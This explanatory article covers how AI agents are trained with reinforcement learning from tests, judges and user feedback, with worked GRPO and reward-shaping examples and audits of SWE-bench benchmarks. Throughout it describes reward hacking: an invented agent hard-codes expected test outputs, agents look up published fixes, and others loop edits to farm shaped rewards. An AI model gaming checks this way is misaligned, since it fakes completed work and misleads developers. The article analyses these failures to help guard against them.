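# Reward sources in the training of AI agents

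## How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system attempts a task, something outside the system turns the attempt into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers now use this method to train AI agents, which are language models that work on a task over many steps, running programs, searching documents and editing files. The reward can come from tests at the end of the task or along the way, from a check of the agent's claims against the sources it retrieved, from a language model that scores the work against a written list of criteria, from the people who use the agent, or from a weighted mix of these. The choice of source matters because the algorithm has no other information about how good an attempt was.

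### Agents, policies and trajectories

In *Agentic RL*, Wolfe defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model starts from some instructions and writes text. If the text contains a tool call, which is a specially formatted request to run a command or open a page, the software around the model pauses the writing, executes the call and adds the result to what the model can read before the model continues. The loop ends when the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit on the number of steps. The environment is everything the tools act on, such as a folder of code, a database or a browser.

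*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process formally. The model is a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action. An action is either plain text, which changes nothing outside the conversation, or a command, which fetches information or alters the environment. The agent sees only part of the environment at any moment, such as the file it has just opened. Earlier training of chat models fitted a much simpler scheme, with one prompt, one response and one score. An agent's attempt runs over many steps, and the environment's reaction to each step can be uncertain. A trajectory is the complete record of one attempt, including every message, tool call and result.

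In this scheme the agent can earn reward for completing the task and smaller amounts for progress at single steps; every other action earns 0. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

θ is the model's adjustable weights, R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over the trajectories the policy produces. The task enters this formula only through R. The verifier is whatever turns an attempt into R, and it may be a test suite, another program, a model or a person. An outcome reward scores the result of the whole attempt, while a process reward scores single steps or the way the agent did the work.

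### An invented task with four attempts

In an invented task, a software library misreads certain dates. The agent must repair the bug in the date parser and write a short note that explains the repair and cites the library's documentation. Ten hidden tests check the parser, and three of them pass on the original code. The policy makes four attempts.

| Attempt | What the agent does | Hidden tests passed | Claims in the note that the documentation supports |
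|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repairs the bug | 10 of 10 | 4 of 4 |
| B | Nearly repairs the bug, missing one case | 9 of 10 | 4 of 4 |
| C | Hard-codes the expected outputs and writes a polished note | 10 of 10 | 2 of 5 |
| D | Changes nothing and asks a question | 3 of 10 | 1 of 1 |

The hard-coded program in attempt C returns a stored answer for each date in the tests and still misreads other dates. Hiding the tests makes hard-coding harder but does not rule it out. Suppose that in C the agent found the expected outputs in the repository's history. A programmer reading the four attempts would rank A first and B a close second, and would reject C. D is harder to rank without knowing whether the question was necessary.

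### One update with GRPO

The oldest method of this family, REINFORCE, raises the probability of actions that led to high reward and lowers the probability of actions that led to low reward, so it needs a standard for what counts as high. PPO (proximal policy optimization), for years the usual choice, trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy itself, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which saves computation by doing without the second model. The policy attempts the same question several times, and the average reward of those attempts serves as the standard. According to Wolfe, GRPO is the most common choice for training agents, though the developers of the model GLM-5.2 went back to PPO for long tasks, where attempts at the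 same task break into different numbers of pieces of very different lengths.

An update starts by sampling several attempts at the same task, which differ because the policy chooses its words partly at random. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, but the example here uses four, which is enough to show the arithmetic. Each attempt by an agent needs its own clean copy of the environment. Otherwise, edits made in attempt A could appear in attempt B.

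The verifier then scores the attempts. A common rule for code gives 1 to a program that passes every test and 0 to any other. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) state it formally in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. Under this rule, A, B, C and D earn 1, 0, 1 and 0.

Next comes the comparison within the group. The advantage of an attempt is

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

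The mean of the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0 is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. *OR Else* (2026) points out that these values depend on which convention for the standard deviation a developer uses. Dividing the summed squared deviations by three instead of four gives advantages of about ±0.87. The signs stay the same, and the sign determines whether an attempt becomes more or less likely.

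In the last step, the algorithm changes the model's weights. Each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. Developers commonly leave out the tokens that came back from tools, so that the model does not learn to imitate a test program's output. Two mechanisms keep the change small. The first uses ρ, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. The objective takes the smaller of ρ × advantage and the same product with ρ clipped to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a token from attempt A by more than a fifth does not increase the objective any further. The second mechanism is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

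C's stored answers and A's real repair both receive +1, so the update reinforces both attempts in the same way. If C is shorter than A, each of its tokens is reinforced more strongly, because the original GRPO objective averages over the tokens of each attempt. B and D both receive −1. In B, the −1 applies to the correct diagnosis of the bug as well as to the single mistake, which raises the separate problem of crediting individual steps.

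The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage measures an answer only against other answers to the same prompt. If all four attempts pass, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. If the verifier had rejected C, the rewards would have been 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, and the advantages would have been +1.73 for A and −0.58 for each of the others. Accepting C therefore trains the policy towards hard-coding instead of away from it, and reduces the advantage of the real repair from 1.73 to 1.

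The problem is worse on difficult tasks. If A had also failed, C would be the only success in the group and would get +1.73. With all-or-nothing rewards, the advantage of a passing attempt is √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of attempts that pass, so a single pass in sixteen gets about +3.9. This is useful when the rare pass is an honest solution, but hazardous when honest solutions are out of reach and only a shortcut passes. Some researchers don't divide by the standard deviation, because the division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts agree. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that omitting it weakens the signal from questions that only a few attempts solve. Omitting it would also not fix the problem in the original example, since A and C would each get +0.5.

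*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, draws the general lesson from a theoretical analysis of GRPO. The analysis shows that for any reward of 0 or 1, GRPO raises the probability of success above its starting level, where "success" means whatever the verifier accepts, including what it accepts by mistake.

### Why every reward is a stand-in

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which builds Alibaba's Qwen models, doubts that any verifier, even an improved one, can be good enough for long. Its argument starts from the fact that nobody can measure a person's intent directly. Tests, scoring lists and learned models are computable approximations of that intent. People also leave much of what they want unstated, and often discover an expectation only when something violates it. For example, whoever set the date-parsing task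 did not write "do not store the answers" because they had not thought of it.

The team's second point is that training widens a gap between the reward and the intent. The gap may do little harm when people only use the reward to grade finished work. But once the reward drives thousands of updates, any behaviour that exploits the gap to score well becomes more common. The team concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy improves.

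Researchers disagree about how far this applies to programming. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Gandhudi (2026) argues that verifiers are exact in mathematics and code, but that elsewhere they are proxies at an unmeasured distance from the true aim, so a rising reward looks the same whether the policy is improving or cheating. Gupta and Joshi present evidence against the claim that verifiers in mathematics and code are exact. One audit they cite tested four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on correct answers written in a different form, such as 0.5 for 1/2, and the configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. In another study, an automated attacker that was allowed repeated tries found a patch known to be wrong that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Code has the advantage that a developer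 can run more tests to find out whether a patch is wrong. But Gandhudi's concern about rising reward applies to code too, because the reward of 1 that C earned looks the same on a training chart as the 1 that A earned.

Verifiers go wrong in two directions. A false positive gives reward to a bad attempt, and a false negative withholds it from a good one. Gupta and Joshi write r* for the reward that the designer intends and r̃ for the reward that the verifier gives. The two error rates are then

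false positive rate = P(r̃ = 1 | r* = 0)

false negative rate = P(r̃ = 0 | r* = 1)

The first is the share of bad attempts that the verifier accepts, and the second is the share of good attempts that it rejects. If only a complete repair counts as good, the example has three bad attempts and one good one. The tests accept the good attempt and one of the bad ones (C).

Both rates depend on what the designer intends. B deserves its 0 if the tenth test checks a real date format. The 0 would be a false negative if that test required something the task never mentioned. This does happen. The Qwen team found tests that hard-code a typo as the expected output. D's 0 might also be a false negative, if the bug report was so vague that asking was the right thing to do. Gupta and Joshi observe that in mathematics, a correct answer that rests on flawed reasoning is a false positive only if the designer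 cares about the reasoning.

Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what its designer wanted it to measure. The Qwen team classes it as a special case of the false positive. An ordinary false positive comes from a gap in the tests. If the suite had lacked its tenth test, for example, B would have passed despite its flaw. In a hack, the agent exploits leaked information, for example by downloading the original repair from the internet. C is an example of a hack. The final score does not distinguish the two cases, but the trajectory can, because it records where the agent found the answers. Under GRPO, an agent can learn a hack without planning it. A shortcut found by luck in one attempt gets a positive advantage, which makes it more likely to appear in the next batch.

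### Three measures of a verifier

The Qwen team judges verifiers by three qualities. Scalability is whether the verifier can produce its signal efficiently enough for the number of attempts that training needs. Faithfulness is how much of the user's true intent the signal reflects. Robustness is whether the verifier's judgments remain reliable on varied and adversarial inputs, and as the policy improves against them.

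The ten tests measure faithfulness poorly because they check the parser but not the note, so the three unsupported claims in C do not lower its reward. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, finds that the difficulty of verifying what an agent did often limits training more than the agent's raw ability does. The survey divides verification into checking that the reward reflects what the agent executed and checking that evidence supports the agent's claims. A program that grades only the agent's own summary can fail the first check, because the summary may describe work that never ran. The ten tests do run the code, but they do not check whether evidence supports the agent's claims.

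According to the Qwen team, most existing verifiers achieve only two of the three qualities of scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's behaviour) are scalable and relatively robust but check only a small part of what was intended. Language models acting as judges are scalable and faithful, but a policy in training can learn to exploit them. Review by human experts is faithful and robust but does not scale.

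This claim needs testing, and the team's own figures already cast doubt on it. On three sets of software-repair tasks, one of the team's models, trained without a monitor for shortcuts, passed the tests in about 69% of attempts. In 28.57% of all attempts, or roughly four in ten passes, the model passed and also triggered the monitor, for example by looking up the published repair. The monitor flags suspicious behaviour and does not prove that the shortcut produced the pass, but "relatively robust" is still a generous description of such tests. The team's account of user feedback is also hard to reconcile with the claim, because it comes close to attributing all three qualities to a single source. The team calls users the most faithful verifiers and relatively robust ones, and proposes to draw on their feedback at large scale.

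## When the reward arrives and which actions it credits

A verifier can score each action immediately, reward the agent for reaching a milestone, score the finished attempt, or wait until people have used the result before scoring it.

| When the reward arrives | Example in the date-parsing task | Evidence available by then |
|---|---|---|
| After each action | The environment reruns the tests after every edit | The state of the files at that moment |
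| At a milestone | The agent writes a script that reproduces the bug | One part of the task is complete |
| At the end of the attempt | The hidden tests run on the submitted parser | The result, as far as the tests cover it |
| Hours to weeks after delivery | A user reports a date that the parser still misreads | How the result works in use |

When a reward arrives does not determine which actions it should credit. For example, a developer can wait until an attempt is over and then divide its score among the earlier actions. Deciding how to assign the credit is called the credit assignment problem, and researchers have not agreed on a solution. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counts 56 core methods for language models in work from January 2024 to July 2026.

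### One number for 100,000 tokens

Basic GRPO applies the same advantage, computed for the whole attempt, to every token, as the formula in *ProAS* (2026) shows. Suppose the model writes 100,000 tokens in attempt A, and the edit that repairs the parser takes up 200 of them. The update then reinforces each token of a mistyped command or a search in the wrong folder as strongly as each token of the repair, which accounts for only 0.2% of the attempt's weight.

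Training can still work because the errors partly cancel across attempts. If A and B both begin by reproducing the bug, the update makes that step more probable in A and less probable in B. Over many attempts, these changes nearly cancel for steps that are equally common in good and bad attempts, but not for steps that affect the outcome. This takes many attempts because each one provides so little information. Eight attempts of 50 actions each give the algorithm only eight numbers with which to judge 400 actions. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), which concerns agents that work through a command line, similarly criticizes group statistics for summarizing whole attempts without identifying which change to the environment altered the outcome.

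The problem is worst for failed attempts, because GRPO penalizes their useful steps, such as B's diagnosis, along with their mistakes. One remedy is to give failed attempts partial reward. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) compares the code in a failed attempt with the code in every successful attempt of the group, and sets the partial reward by their average similarity. This needs no extra labels, but it requires at least one successful attempt and relies on the verifier to identify successes correctly. In the example, B would earn credit for resembling both A and the hard-coded program in C.

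### Returns and turn-level advantages

A finer method starts from the return, the sum of the rewards from a given step onward:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗr_T

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, T is the last step and γ is the discount from the first section. The sum leaves out earlier rewards because the action at step t cannot have caused them.

If the only reward is a final score R, the return from step t is γᵀ⁻ᵗR, where γ is the discount factor and T is the last step. With γ = 1, every action receives the same credit. With γ = 0.99 and 50 steps, the first action receives 0.61R and the last receives R. Discounting therefore gives actions more credit just for coming later, even though the decisive one may well have come early.

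To separate useful actions from useless ones, the algorithm needs to know what return to expect at each point. A turn is one message from the model, usually with a tool call, together with the result that comes back. The turn-level advantage is

Aₜ = Gₜ − V(sₜ)

where V(sₜ) is the average return that the policy would get if it continued from state sₜ. An action gets a positive value if it led to more than the policy usually achieves from there.

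In PPO, the second model supplies V. A method called GiGPO avoids the need for a second model by finding states that several attempts at the same task reached. Suppose that A and B have both reproduced the bug and have not yet edited anything. A then earns 1 and B earns 0, so the average from that state is 0.5. A's next action receives +0.5 and B's next action receives −0.5. The comparison starts where the attempts diverge, so B's failure does not count against the shared work before that point. The method's weakness is that two attempts in a large repository will seldom have identical files after a few edits.

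Another approach is to have a language model divide the final score among the turns. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) includes this among its baselines. A judge reads the conversation and gives each turn k a weight wₖ, and the turn's reward is wₖR. This can separate the strong turns of a successful attempt from the weak ones, but if R is 0, every turn gets 0 whatever its weight, so the diagnosis in B still earns no reward.

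### Paying for progress without paying for loops

A developer can also add rewards along the way, called reward shaping, instead of dividing the final score, but this easily goes wrong. Suppose the environment runs the ten tests after every edit and gives a reward of 0.1 for each test that starts to pass, with no penalty when a test breaks again. Repairing the bug directly takes the count from three to ten and earns 0.7, plus 1 at the end, for a total of 1.7. An agent can also repeatedly add and delete one line that fixes a single test. Each pair of edits earns 0.1, so forty edits earn 2.0. The best policy under this reward is to toggle the line until the agent has almost run out of steps and then repair the bug.

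*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids the problem. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that says how promising a state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

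F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The extra reward is the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one. Over a whole attempt, with the usual discounting, the extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain in the sum. If the potential of the final state is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. The best policy under the shaped reward is therefore also the best under the original reward, and near-optimal policies remain near-optimal.

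In the toggling example, let Φ be 0.1 times the number of passing tests. With γ = 1, adding the line earns +0.1 and deleting it earns −0.1, so the loop gives no net reward. With γ = 0.99 and three tests passing at the start, the two edits earn +0.096 and −0.103. Their discounted sum is about −0.006, the same as the agent would get for two steps that leave the number of passing tests unchanged.

The guarantee has several conditions.

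- The potential may depend on the state but not on the action that the agent chooses there. It may also depend on the history of states, as *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows, which suits agents that see only part of their environment.
- The shaping term must use the same γ as the return. If γ is 1, every attempt must be certain to end, which a limit on steps ensures.
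- The potential must be zero wherever an attempt ends, including at the step limit. Otherwise the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on where the agent stopped. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that training in episodes of finite length often breaks this condition.
- The potential must stay fixed during training. According to Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the classical guarantee covers only potentials that do not change over time, whereas many current methods keep revising theirs. Versions of the theorem for changing potentials exist, but they require a specific structure.

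Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse result, that no other form of added reward is sure to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Rewarding each milestone only once, for example, stops the toggling but can still change what the agent should do. Suppose a patch always passes nine of ten tests, while a full rewrite passes all ten with probability 0.3 and otherwise fixes nothing. If only a complete repair counts, the expected reward is 0.3 for the rewrite and 0 for the patch. With a one-time bonus of 0.1 per newly passing test, the patch earns 0.6 for six such tests. The rewrite would add seven, so its expected reward is 0.3 × 1.7 = 0.51, and the agent should now choose the patch, even though it leaves the repair incomplete. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) likewise distinguishes one-time bonuses, which do not accumulate but can alter preferences,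 from bonuses at every step, which can also reward an agent for taking longer.

The guarantee has a drawback under GRPO. With γ = 1, correct shaping subtracts 0.3 from the total of each of the four attempts A to D, so it disappears completely when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) sums the shaping terms for sequence-level GRPO without setting the last potential to zero, which leaves the potential of the finished answer. In the example, that would add 0.7 to A and C, 0.6 to B and nothing to D, relative to the start. This guidance is no longer neutral, because it rewards the share of tests that pass.

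So shaping can help only if the algorithm credits individual steps. Even then, shaping lowers the return from state s by Φ(s) for every action. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using Φ as the initial estimate of each state's value. A good potential is a good first guess about how an attempt will turn out, so it can save the learner time, but it doesn't add to what the final reward measures.

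### Tracing the final verdict back to actions

*VICT* (verifier-instrumented credit tracing; Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits actions using the individual facts that the final verifier checks. A program that checks an online purchase, for instance, tests facts such as whether the product is of the right type and whether the price is within budget. Normally the algorithm receives only the resulting score. VICT keeps the individual facts and works out which actions produced them.

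First, an engineer writes an adapter that exposes the facts, and checks that they reproduce the original score on both real and deliberately altered attempts. The method then links an action to a fact if the log shows that the action changed it, revealed evidence for it, made it final or broke a rule. Next, it looks for a small set of facts that decided the result, by changing them on paper and recomputing the score. Actions linked to those facts receive a correction:

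final advantage = advantage of the attempt + λ × traced credit

The method caps the traced credit, and λ sets its scale. If the evidence is missing or ambiguous, the action keeps the attempt's ordinary advantage.

In one of the paper's illustrations, an agent has to buy a tuxedo shirt in a certain colour and size. It selects the right colour and size on a T-shirt's page and buys the T-shirt. Outcome-only training penalizes every action equally. VICT gives the two selections a positive correction and the purchase a negative one. With the default settings, a typical correction is about half the size of a typical advantage, so a useful step in an attempt with an advantage of −1 would end up near −0.5. The update would still discourage that step, but less than outcome-only training does.

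The experiments used ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shop. The table gives success rates for a model with 7 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs.

| How the training assigns credit | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Dense reward for the verifier's facts | 88.6% | 78.2% |
| Credit for final actions only, such as the purchase | 86.1% | 75.4% |
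| Traced credit with the links shuffled at random | 79.4% | 67.3% |
| Full VICT | 93.7% | 83.6% |

The most informative control is the shuffled version, which corrects the same number of actions as VICT but picks the wrong ones. It hardly improves on GRPO, so the benefit comes from crediting the right actions. However, the simpler dense reward already gives about two thirds of the improvement. Competing methods that don't use the verifier's internal information also do well. On ALFWorld, GiGPO reaches 90.8% and the best of these methods reaches 91.4%, though its scores vary between runs by as much as VICT's lead over it. VICT's lead on WebShop is clearer, at 7.4 points.

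Each adapter took between 6.5 and 11.5 hours to write, and training on the two main benchmarks took 12% to 17% longer. VICT needs a verifier that an engineer can break into parts, so it cannot use a judge that gives only an overall impression. It does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same, and it inherits the verifier's mistakes. In attempt C, the edit that stores the expected outputs makes seven more tests pass. Tracing would find and reinforce that edit specifically, whereas ordinary GRPO spreads the same reward over the entire attempt.

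### Estimates in hindsight and hints in text

Many tasks have no verifier that comes apart so neatly. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Orchard*, a framework for training agents, ask a model to estimate progress instead. They collected about 107,000 attempts at software repairs from two strong teacher models. Some 32,500 of these failed, and developers usually throw such attempts away. The team showed each failed attempt to the teacher that had produced it, along with the test result, and asked for the probability of success at each step. The teacher marks the key steps, and interpolation fills in the rest. The credit for a step is the change in the estimate:

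cₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

This has the form of potential-based shaping with γ = 1, but the team does not use it as a reward. Instead, the team selects stretches in which every step raises the estimate by at least 0.05, typically about two steps long, and trains the new model to imitate only those steps. Suppose the estimate for B rises from 0.2 to 0.5 when the agent reproduces the bug, rises to 0.8 when it finds the cause, and falls to 0.1 when it submits the flawed patch. The team would train the new model on the first two steps and leave out the last. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the team returns to one normalized advantage per attempt.

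The teacher's numbers are judgments about which parts of the work were promising. They are not probabilities in the strict sense, because given that an attempt failed, the probability that it succeeded is zero at every step. Peng and colleagues report that the estimate rises and then falls in 98.9% of the attempts they annotated, and they take this as a sign that it tracks real progress. This is weak evidence, because a teacher with access to the outcome would be expected to end on a low number anyway.

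Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, goes further and corrects single messages. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the company's agent can produce hundreds of thousands of tokens in one attempt, so the final reward is a poor guide to where something went wrong. In its example, an agent calls a tool that does not exist, gets the error "Tool not found" and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The bad call has almost no effect on the final reward, so training barely discourages it.

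To correct a faulty message, Cursor inserts a short hint just before it, such as a reminder that lists the available tools. With the hint in context, the same model gives the wrong tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it, for that turn only, while the reward for the whole attempt still applies. The model can therefore learn what to do instead at that turn, which a single number could not convey.

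Cursor also applied the method to coding style and communication, but gives no figure for how much it helped. The nearest measurement is from *Orchard*, which also trained a model towards a teacher's probabilities, but used a much larger teacher and trained on every token. This raised the share of SWE-bench Verified repair tasks the model solved from 61.4% to 66.1%, and to 69.3% when combined with GRPO. These figures are better evidence for detailed feedback in general than for hints. A hint also depends on a person or program correctly deciding that the message was a mistake.

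### What early reward costs

VICT and Orchard's estimates credit early actions, but only after the attempt is over. A reward that arrives during the work depends on a judgment made before anyone knows the outcome, and good work often looks bad halfway through. Suppose that A's repair requires rewriting the parser, and that only two tests pass for ten turns, while C stores one expected output after another and passes more tests with every edit. A reward based on passing tests would be higher for C during most of that time.

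A wrong early judgment only slows learning if it enters the reward as a potential, because later terms cancel it. If it is added as a plain bonus, the error stays in the total. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that when a language model writes or supplies an unrestricted reward, its bad outputs can change which policy is best. It recommends using the model's scores as potentials and monitoring for malformed scores, because if more than about 1% are malformed, they would undermine the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

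Delaying the reward also has drawbacks. At the end of the attempt, A has caught up with C, but the tests cannot distinguish between them. A user's complaint about a misread date could do so weeks later, but by then the developer may have trained the policy through many further updates and would still have to trace the complaint to one edit among thousands of actions.

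## Tests run once at the end

Final tests are automatic checks that run once, after the agent has finished. Nobody could write them by hand for hundreds of thousands of training tasks, so developers extract them from changes that programmers have already made to real software.

### Turning a merged change into a reward

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, people propose changes to a project by submitting pull requests, which the project's maintainers review and may merge. A pull request often links to an issue, such as a bug report, and often includes new tests. The issue can then serve as a task description, the code change as a known solution, and the tests as a way to check other solutions.

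*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers of the Qwen models turn pull requests into training tasks. A language model splits the merged change into a fix patch, which edits the program, and a test patch, which edits the tests. The pipeline discards pull requests without tests. An agent then sets up the project as it was before the fix and writes a script that runs the programmers' tests or, if those are hard to run, new tests of its own.

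*MEnvAgent* (2026) states the acceptance rule in two stages. The tests must fail with only the test patch applied, which confirms that the bug is there, and then pass when the fix patch is applied too. In training, the policy's edits replace the fix patch, and the reward is 1 if the script reports a pass and 0 otherwise.

The suite usually includes both tests that fail until the bug is fixed and regression tests, which pass before the fix and should still pass after it, so they catch damage to other functions. In the date-parsing task, seven tests fail on the original code and the other three are regression tests.

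A script can satisfy the two-stage rule without running the program. If it searches the source file for a line of the official fix, it will fail before the fix and pass after it. Chen and colleagues therefore have a language model read each script and reject those that only match text. On a benchmark of 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that distinguished the unfixed code from the fixed code in 85.0% of cases, but in only 77.8% once the text-matching scripts were excluded. The team produced 807,693 tasks from about 33.3 million pull requests.

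### Known answers and final states

The same approach works outside programming if the designer knows what the right result looks like. In an answer match, a program extracts the agent's final answer, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a stored one. Suppose the agent has to find how many releases of the date library contain the bug, and the stored answer is 4. The program has to accept "four" and "4 releases" too. This easily goes wrong, as it did with the mathematics checkers that rejected 0.5 for 1/2. The agent may also guess a short answer correctly, and on a yes-or-no question guessing earns the reward half the time.

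If the agent acts on a database or a computer, the program can inspect the result. Suppose an agent has to move an airline passenger to a later flight. The developer carries out the correct actions once and saves the resulting database. After each attempt, the program compares the agent's database with the saved one and returns 1 if they match. On a desktop computer, a script might check that a file exists or that a spreadsheet cell contains the right total. These checks accept any route to the result, so agents can do the same steps in different orders.

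The designer has to decide how much of the final state to compare. Checking only the passenger's booking would miss that the agent had also cancelled someone else's. Comparing the entire database would catch this, but would also reject an attempt that picked a different, equally good seat. For some tasks, the correct outcome is no change, for example when a customer requests a refund that the airline's rules forbid. An agent that does nothing then earns a reward of 1, even if it never answers the customer.

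### What a pass leaves out

A test sends chosen inputs to a program and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A pass shows that the program produced the expected outputs in that environment, but not that it handles other inputs or that another programmer could maintain the code.

One task from SWE-bench Verified illustrates a false negative. The task is to make Pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, use type hints when it draws diagrams. The official fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The name does not appear in the task description, so a correct fix that gives its helper a different name fails with an import error before the tests check its behaviour.

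*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) covers 60 patches for the web framework Django that pass the benchmark's tests but fail a strengthened suite, and 30 that pass both. On inspection, three of the 30 were wrong, because each mishandles an input that the official fix handles but neither suite tests. Eight of the 60 rejected patches were correct. Seven of these had failed because the stronger tests required details of the official fix that the issue does not specify, such as the text of a message, and one because its test was broken. Adding tests therefore removed some false positives (wrong patches that pass) but created some false negatives (correct patches that fail). The study chose its patches by test result, so these counts do not show how common bad patches are.

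### Audits of two benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing finished models. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes how one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, was built. The benchmark's makers collected merged pull requests from Python projects and kept those with at least one test that fails before the merge and passes after it. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and removing tasks with vague issues or overly strict tests left 500.

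Many flaws survived this review, as OpenAI found in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demand a particular implementation, as in the Pylint case.
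- In 18.8%, the tests check functions that the description does not mention. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems, for example, and the task describes only one of them.
- The remaining 5.1% have other defects.

The 59.4% figure covers only the audited tasks and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The audit selected tasks that the model failed, so it mostly finds false negatives, where a test is too strict. It tends to miss tests that are too lenient, because the model passes them.

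If nobody could solve those 16% from the description alone, scores would level off at about 84%. But Vals AI's public ranking, *SWE-bench Verified*, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.00% in September 2026. One explanation is that models have seen the solutions. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled which version of Django had introduced a parameter that the tests require but the description doesn't mention. Newer models may also be better at guessing the names that maintainers would choose. In both cases, passing depends on something other than the repair that the task describes. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

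OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, as a replacement. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-bench Pro as well. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents supervised by a researcher then reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Panels of five engineers reviewed the same tasks and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

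This audit did look for lenient tests. The engineers named low coverage as the most common issue in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. Lenient tests may be harder to notice, because a reviewer who sees a sensible patch fail has a reason to check the test, but a patch that passes gives no such reason.

### What maintainers would merge

Another way to evaluate tests is to have the software's maintainers review patches. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones.

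METR divides acceptance rates by this 68% to correct for strict or inconsistent reviewing, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets a corrected rate of 50%. The corrected rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without the correction. Even with the correction, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

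The number of these rejections that count as false positives depends on what the designer wants. Some patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, which the tests should have caught. Others were badly written, which the tests were not designed to measure. The results were very similar when METR counted every patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, so the complaints were not all minor.

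The comparison disadvantages the agents because they could not revise their patches after feedback, as human programmers usually do. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of producing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also about a year old.

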